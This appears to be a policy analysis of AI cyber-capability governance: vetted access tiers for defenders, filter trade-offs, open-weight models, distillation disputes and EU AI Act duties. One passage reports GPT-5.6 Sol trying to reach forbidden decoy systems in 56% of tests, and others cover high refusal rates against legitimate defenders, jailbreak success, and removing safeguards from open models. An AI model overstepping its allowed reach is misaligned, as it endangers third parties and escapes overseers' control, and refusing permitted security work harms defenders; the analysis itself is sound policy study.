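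Breaches of the 2021 rule can be hard to detect. A hacking tool can be emailed abroad without passing through customs, and BIS depends heavily on exporters to ask honest questions about their customers. The shutdown of Fable 5, by contrast, was obvious to anyone who tried to use it. But if Anthropic had blocked only foreign nationals, BIS would have needed a way to find those who got through, and Anthropic itself had no way to identify them. The letter of 26 June solved this problem by naming organisations and allowing access for all their foreign employees. A developer can restrict access to a list of organisations far more easily than it can check the citizenship of millions of people.

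The penalties were strong enough to make Anthropic obey, but their effect on other developers is less clear. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Yet Anthropic had given the government a preview and still lost its models three days after release. Another developer might cooperate more closely, or might decide that cooperation offers little protection. Amazon's role adds to the uncertainty, because researchers may be slower to report a jailbreak if they think the government will respond by withdrawing a product that their employer or customers use.

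The 2021 rule probably makes it harder for some hostile governments to buy American hacking tools, though they can still look for sellers in countries outside the Wassenaar group. It burdens defenders relatively little. The 2026 order kept everyone, including attackers, from using Fable 5 for 18 days and led to a safeguard against one technique. Defenders also lost access to both models for part or all of that period, and Fable 5 has been more restrictive since. Neither the government nor Anthropic has pointed to an attack that the order prevented.

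Anthropic says it wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. Kessler told the July hearing that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

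## Giving defenders access that attackers are refused

A developer can choose who uses a model's hacking skills even if it can't separate the defensive skills from the offensive ones. Before the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to offer some users different levels of access based on the work they do. The order instead divided Anthropic's users by citizenship, which the company had no way to check.

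### The models that prompted the restrictions

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

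The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested Mythos Preview on two "cyber ranges", which are simulations of multi-step attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish. Anthropic gives no success rate, so the result doesn't show how reliably the model can do this. An attacker can retry after a failure, but on a real network each failure gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

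OpenAI restricted a model for similar reasons in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a public version with strong safeguards and gave a small group of testers full use of the cyber features. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI would not name the companies.

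### The cost of filtering everyone

A developer could instead give everyone the same model and rely on a filter to block malicious requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that the filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious, and the filter blocks 95 of them and lets five through. It also blocks about 20,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 210 for each malicious request it blocks.

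Improving the filter's detection would barely change the ratio of legitimate to malicious requests it blocks. Even if it caught every malicious request, that ratio would still be about 200 to 1, because so few of the users are attackers.

A 2% average error rate can also hide a much heavier burden on defenders. If one legitimate request in 50 were security work, a filter that blocked all of it and nothing else would have the same error rate. Actual safeguards are more selective. Anthropic's public models, for example, will review code and help with known flaws, but may refuse to analyse malware or confirm that an exploit works. Still, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across frontier models.

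OpenAI's tests of Astra measured one side of this trade-off. In jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Judging whether the improvement was worthwhile would also require knowing how many legitimate requests Astra refused. OpenAI has warned that there will be some, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

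Vetting users changes how many legitimate requests a filter blocks for each malicious one. Suppose, again for illustration, that only one request in a million from vetted users is malicious. The same filter would block about 21,000 of their legitimate requests for each malicious one, so the developer has a strong reason to relax it for them while keeping it for everyone else. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The approval process had information about who was asking that the safeguards lacked. But attackers will apply too, and any who are accepted get a more helpful model than they would have under a uniform filter.

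### Who qualifies and what the companies check

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members based on how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

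Other defenders can apply to the company's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the rules OpenAI published in November.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations; multi-factor login |
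| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised mock attacks, exploit development | Also evidence of past security work, staff background checks and controls on devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
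| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, exploit development | Separate approval with stronger verification |

Suppose the hospital's security team finds malware on a server and wants Claude to help analyse it. An administrator applies for the Defense tier, gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and describes the team's work. The hospital must also attest that staff use multi-factor login and replace their access keys every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

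The hospital would need the Red Team tier to stage a mock attack on itself. It would have to show that it has an established security programme and that its testers have recognised certificates or other evidence of their work. Anthropic aims to process these applications within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays. If the hospital hired a testing firm, the firm would have to apply and then get a second approval to work for clients. That approval would let the hospital receive a finished report, but not question the model or see its raw answers.

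OpenAI checks individuals through a company called Persona. According to Biometric Update, the checks include government identification and signals such as the condition of the user's device. Approval does not give access to every model. By the end of November, users could get Astra with fewer refusals only inside an organisation that OpenAI had approved for Daybreak Red, and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required another approval. On the newer models, the standard safeguards apply until a user turns on the relaxed ones.

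### Records and removal

An identity check confirms who applied, but an honest researcher can later sell access or have their account stolen. Anthropic therefore stores most members' prompts and the model's answers, though some organisations are exempt from storage. By default, its staff can review conversations that automated monitoring flags. At OpenAI, approval for Daybreak does not by itself exempt anyone from its normal data retention.

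Records also reveal repeated attempts, which together are more likely to succeed than a single one. If each attempt at a prohibited request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through nearly 60% of the time, though in practice the attempts would not be independent.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", when it sees activity that breaks its policies. A company can also lose access if it uses it to serve customers without approval. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit on Anthropic's developer platform, the whole organisation's access is suspended until it removes the extra users. OpenAI told individuals to register a physical security key by 1 October or return to the standard safeguards. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can try again after seven days, but neither company's rules mention an appeal to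 anyone outside the company.

### What defenders have gained

In the first weeks, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI used its GPT-5.6-Cyber model to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google fixed.

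Fixes have come much more slowly in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Patching one took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%.

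Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as of November, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026)). Anthropic's figure of 629 may include fixes not yet shown in the ledger, which omits details until a disclosure period ends. But Anthropic had not answered the magazine's request for comment by publication.

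The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Yet Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He had confirmed six, all of low severity. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without an outside review. Many maintainers had asked for this, but it leaves them to sort real flaws from false ones. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same set that severely.

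Companies that own the code they scan can move faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. This suggests that giving a model to people who can change the software matters as much as giving them the strongest model.

It is also unclear how much Glasswing's restricted model, Mythos, contributed. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's experience is evidence that Mythos is better, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

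A patch protects the hospital only after the hospital installs it, and Anthropic's count of patches doesn't measure installation. The volume alone is a problem, since Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation that turns a new patch into a working attack without human involvement. A hospital that takes a month to test and install an update is therefore in more danger than it used to be.

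Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. This saves time but risks breaking a working system.

Counts of fixed flaws also overstate the number of attacks that defenders have prevented. Hackaday notes that only around 200 of the about 95,000 flaws catalogued this year are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list misses undetected attacks, but most flaws probably never lead to an attack.

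### Foreign subsidiaries and borrowed access

A company that works for a hostile government could register a subsidiary in a friendly country and apply for access through it. The subsidiary would have a genuine address and registration number and might employ honest testers with real certificates. Once approved, it could pass exploits to its parent, or the parent could order the subsidiary's staff to share their access.

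Anthropic has some defences against this. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, reviewers consider who the work is ultimately for, whether a member might divert the model's abilities elsewhere, and whether someone could compel the member to give access. Approval covers only one of an organisation's accounts, and in the two higher tiers, only the team named in the application can use the model. A small testing firm that relies on certificates must also have been in business for at least a year. This would stop a new shell company, though someone could buy an older one.

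The documents Anthropic tells applicants to prepare identify the company but not its owners. Reviewers can ask for more, and for the highest tier the US government may know about ownership links that Anthropic would miss. But no check can control what happens to an exploit after the model produces it. A log will show that a subsidiary asked for the exploit, but not that an employee later emailed it to the parent company.

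OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or let outside users reach the model through them. The exception is its partner programme, which lets approved security companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Those companies then share responsibility for vetting users, and OpenAI relies on them to do it carefully.

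### Who chooses the defenders

Critics can fairly say that such schemes favour large, established organisations. Glasswing began with companies whose software much of the world relies on. AppSec Santa's account of the early verification programme suggests that Anthropic mainly approved people with published research, conference talks or credit for finding flaws. A talented newcomer has none of these credentials and may need the tools to earn them.

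The preference for large organisations is partly justified for Glasswing. The hospital did not write most of the software it uses, so it gains more when a large supplier fixes a flaw for all its customers than when it finds that flaw on its own. The argument is weaker for mock attacks, because each organisation has to test its own network. Both companies now admit individuals to their lower tiers. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources (Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). But the subsidy will not help a small team that fails the vetting, and only organisations can enter the highest tiers.

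A related objection is that private companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. These companies have mixed motives. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve paying customers. It also has a reason to be strict, since a publicized attack by one of its approved users would badly damage its business.

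Involving officials creates a different problem. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier, so a foreign electricity company may need approval from a government with its own intelligence interests. Officials could also favour political allies, and the June order showed how abruptly they can override a developer's choices. But someone has to judge doubtful applicants, and intelligence agencies know more about front companies than a software firm does. It may be better to keep officials involved but limit their discretion by publishing the criteria and requiring reasons for a refusal.

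### What a statute would add

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to vet their users or offer defenders access, and no bill requiring either appears to have advanced in Congress. The closest proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would help the government restrict remote use but would not give defenders any rights.

California might already be able to enforce some of these arrangements. If a large developer firmly promised in its safety framework to restrict a dangerous model to vetted users, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise until it revised the framework.

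A statute could require any developer whose model passes a specified test of cyber capability to vet applicants for access. OpenAI already has a workable rule, which allows work on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, so the statute would not need a general definition of a defender. It could require applicants to name their owners, as banks commonly require of companies that open accounts, and punish those who lie. It could also protect legitimate users by setting a deadline for decisions, requiring reasons for a refusal and creating an independent appeal.

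An attacker whom Anthropic removes can apply to OpenAI the next day under the same name, and no single company can fix this weakness. The law could help by requiring companies to report serious misuse to a shared body, which would let each learn from the others' discoveries. But a mistaken report could shut an innocent researcher out of every leading model at once, so the right of appeal would matter even more.

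A regulator could detect many breaches cheaply. It could check whether a developer kept identity records, review a sample of its decisions, and submit test applications from invented companies to see how many succeeded. It should also measure wrongful refusals by submitting a standard set of legitimate security requests. Otherwise, developers would have a strong incentive to refuse too much. China's limit on wrongful refusals is a precedent, though not for security work.

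These powers would not stop a refused attacker from downloading another developer's model. Vetting users also does not prevent a model from exceeding their instructions. In tests without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden decoy systems 56% of the time when it faced a difficult task, while Astra stayed within its task. A model used by a hospital's honest, properly vetted staff could still attack another organization's network, so a statute would need to require limits on what the model can reach as well as checks on who is using it.

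## Open-weight and foreign models beyond the statute's reach

An attacker whom Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse can download an open-weight model and run it where no developer checks identities or reads requests. Many of the strongest such models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and California would struggle to collect a fine from any of them. SB 53 may not cover them anyway. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, roughly a seventeenth of the law's threshold. The value of a domestic limit on hacking ability therefore depends on how long attackers must wait for a comparable open-weight model.

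### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can close a misuser's account, fix a filter that failed, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. A developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as the UK AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who downloads them can often reverse it easily.

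In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice tested altered versions of open models, including ones from Meta and Google. The *Financial Times* removed the safeguards from a Meta model in less than ten minutes, according to its article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), republished by The Irish Times. This implies people with little expertise can now do what once took knowledge and persistence, so a legislature can't rely on a model's refusals once its weights are public.

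Filtering the training data still works as a safeguard after a model is released, at least until someone trains the missing material back in. It suits virology better than hacking, because writing and repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as breaking into it.

### How long a domestic rule buys

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on this index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch report that gave 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag has shrunk since 2024, but the difference between three months and four is too small to show that it is growing again.

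The lag also varies by skill. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied fully to Epoch's estimate of the average lag, the lag would be nearly eight months. However, the post adds that private testers may use outside hosting companies, which can make open models perform worse than they should.

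AISI tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both released in 2026. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and analysing programs. It also had them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's counterpart, assessed the general ability of the same two models. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro.

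| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 | Lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | About 6 months | About 8 months |

Overall, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. V4-Pro's result on the simulated attack falls outside the four-to-seven-month range, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

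AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulations also had no defenders. But AISI did not make a special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated their ability. The biggest uncertainty is whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI's results are not enough to predict this.

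The lag may also provide less protection than it suggests, because the open models are cheap. At advertised prices, one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which helps when a failed attempt has few consequences.

Later results suggest a shorter lag, at least in programming. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and The National Law Review reports that it topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5, then five weeks old. But The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* places it behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks overall. A coding leaderboard also doesn't measure hacking, and AISI planned to test K3 separately once the weights were public.

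### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

A developer that is behind can catch up faster by distillation, training its own model on a leading model's answers. It avoids much of the cost of research this way, but distillation does not copy the leading model's filters.

According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. If the allegation is correct, each account averaged about 1,160 exchanges. A busy programmer might produce that many, so a company trying to detect distillation has to recognise that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts are linked.

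On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not publicly responded by the next day. China's government has rejected similar accusations.

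The public evidence is suggestive but weak. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers, so it was probably trained on text that Claude had written. This finding doesn't show that the text came from Fable, or that Moonshot collected it covertly, since people post Claude's answers all over the web.

The timing also casts some doubt on the government's allegation. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days in total when K3 launched. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May, and who asks for the government's evidence. Moonshot could still have used Fable for a last round of training. It could also have distilled older Claude models. Anthropic had accused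 it of this before K3 appeared, alleging more than 3.4 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts.

Tiered access may also delay open-weight equivalents of a leading model by making distillation harder. If only vetted organisations can query the model, a rival can't easily collect millions of its answers to train on.

### Where export controls still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still reduce the danger, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A government can't recall a published file, so it has to restrict something the foreign developer needs before release. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and technical know-how, and claims that well-designed controls delay China's progress.

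Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek, because developers can also improve their algorithms and designs. The two positions are compatible if the aim is delay. But Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. If he is right, companies can get around even the chip controls.

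Export controls are poorly suited to open model weights because American export law does not cover publicly available software. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on model weights excluded open-weight models (King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*). In August 2025, Kratsios opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Just Security argues that such controls would end open access by forcing developers to check every recipient, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

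China may restrict its own models first. In October 2026, its government published draft export controls on AI technologies. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the thresholds include 10²⁶ operations of training, two trillion weights, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the second threshold. Foreigners could still use certain hosted services.

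A strict version of the draft might do more than any American statute to keep strong Chinese weights from American attackers, though American defenders would lose them too. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the supply but is not stopping it now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, wrote before the draft appeared that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

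### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

A statute could reach the American companies that host Chinese models. Lawfare describes a dispute over making these companies liable for hosting them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

Cloud companies have more leverage over large models than small ones. Even if an attacker compressed Kimi K3 to half a byte per weight, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 18 Nvidia H100 chips have. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. A cloud company could check who they were and cut them off after a complaint, but it usually can't tell which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's machine. An attacker could also rent abroad or choose a smaller model that fits on one computer.

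Identity checks might be more useful at companies that sell access to closed models, where they could hinder distillation. The Atlantic Council compares the problem to spyware, whose makers have long set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls. It cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. American law allowed this, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have military ties. The council wants sellers and resellers to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and governments to track key individuals as well as company names.

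The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly favours focusing on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring over denying access to chips. These measures would expose a subsidiary that used its real name, but they would be less effective against thousands of accounts in false names unless sellers also verified individuals.

### A ban on foreign models

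Congress could forbid Americans to use Chinese models at all. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. This is doubtful because copies are already on private computers and a user can rename a file. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as Chinese. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, so a ban might cover an American company's product if it was built on Qwen.

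A hospital would obey a ban on use, but an intruder willing to break into its database would probably ignore it. The critics' dual-use argument therefore applies almost exactly to such a ban.

Restrictions on publishing weights also raise a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, a system that requires official permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

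### The model-theft bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, targets distillation. It would allow sanctions and export restrictions and create a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written by Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but raises four objections.

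Maldonado first objects that the definition of extraction depends heavily on violations of a company's terms of service. These are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, so a developer could make harmless conduct grounds for federal sanctions by changing its terms. She would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. That would cover the conduct Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, but it might miss a subsidiary that opened an account honestly and then collected millions of answers.

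She also objects that the government would probably rely on AI companies' own accusations when it added names to the list. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. The K3 dispute supports her objection, because outsiders still can't tell whether Moonshot distilled Fable, and Fable's developer competes with Moonshot.

Her third proposal would explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. The bill applies only to extraction from closed models, so open-source developers have less to fear for now. Security researchers may need the protection more, since they often send closed models large numbers of unusual requests.

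Finally, Maldonado asks the government to explain its own practices. The Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions, which could tempt it to use training to get around a commercial model's refusals. She regards training on a lawfully licensed model as quite different from fraud, but wants Congress to say so. This would make the law easier to defend abroad but would not help with enforcement.

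Even with these changes, the bill would punish a company only after it had gained the ability, and the published weights would remain available. Sanctions could deter a company that needs American customers or suppliers, but they would do little to prevent improvements that a foreign developer made on its own.

### Release only after testing

A legislature could instead require developers to test a model before they publish its weights. Google says it already runs safety evaluations before releasing open models. A person close to Meta told the *Financial Times* that Meta withholds any version it judges a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

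Testers would first have to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker will. A test of the model's ordinary refusals would be a poor measure of its danger after release. Answer.AI's objection to SB 1047, that the law should cover deployment but not release, also applies here. But publication is a developer's last chance to prevent misuse of its model, which is a strong reason to impose the duty then.

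A regulator could detect a violation more easily in a published model than in a secret training run, because it could download the model and repeat the tests. The rule's main weakness is that it would bind only domestic developers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot in April 2026, scored about 152. If the rule stopped OpenAI from releasing its next open model, people could still download Kimi K2.6.

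Foreign developers may also take fewer precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

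### What defenders gain from open weights

Open weights also help defenders directly. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records or details of its security weaknesses to an outside company. AISI adds that users can adapt such a model to their own work and its developer can't change or withdraw it. A security team using a downloaded model would have kept working when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June.

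Foreign open-weight models are good enough for defensive work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. Graphistry said it was the first open model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier work. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai, the model's developer, might have distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to it. Newcomers and small teams that fail Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetting can also use open models.

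A delay is still useful despite these benefits. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. Suppose the lag is four months, a supplier takes two weeks to write a patch, and a hospital takes another month to install it. By the time the lag ends, the hospital will have patched any flaw reported in about the first eleven weeks. Each new frontier model gives defenders another head start, provided they get access to it first.

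Glasswing's results show that repairs to open-source software have been much slower than that. At this slower rate, attackers with a downloaded model would find many of the same flaws still unrepaired after four months or even seven. Paying more people to check and repair open-source software might therefore protect the hospital better than another month's delay.

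## The European Union's power to inspect, restrict and fine

California has little power over a developer in Beijing, but that developer may still want European customers. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order the model off the market and fine the developer.

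The developers' duties began a year earlier, on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the developers' duties among those that already apply.

### The training data summary

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model under an open licence can be exempt from some documentation duties but still needs the copyright policy and the summary, as the news site Arab48 reported in October 2026.

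California's AB 2013 never defines how detailed its "high-level summary" has to be. The Commission avoided this problem by publishing a template in July 2025, which has three parts:

- General information, including the types of data and their approximate size. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- Sources. The developer names its large public datasets and its web crawlers, and says whether it used licensed material, users' data or synthetic data. It must also list the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, ranked by how much it took.
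- Processing, meaning the steps the developer took to respect copyright owners' objections and to remove illegal content.

A developer therefore can't give "the Internet" as its source. xAI asked whether it could do that in California. A developer whose crawler visited a million domains has to name 100,000 of them. The size ranges are much less informative, because the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom.

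A health official looking for pathogen research would still learn little. A large scientific publisher might appear in the list of domains, but the list wouldn't show which of its papers the developer kept. A small virology archive would probably not appear at all. The question about illegal content wouldn't help either, because most virology is legal.

These gaps are easier to defend if the summary is meant for copyright owners. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission wants copyright owners and others with legitimate interests to be able to find out whether their work may have been used and to exercise their rights. A newspaper, for example, can look for its own domain in the list. The Commission can ask the developer for more information, so it doesn't have to rely on the summary.

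### Duties above 10²⁵ operations

The Act imposes further duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the legal definition. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, could spread widely, and significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or harm to things like public health and security.

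The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts (the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). It might need this power for some of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with just over half the computation that triggers the presumption.

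Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

1. test it by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Most of these are process duties like those in SB 53. But the duty to mitigate allows the Commission to decide that a developer did too little even if it followed its own safety framework. California's attorney general can't make that argument under SB 53. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, though, so the Commission would have to persuade a court that the remaining danger was too great.

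### The Code of Practice as evidence

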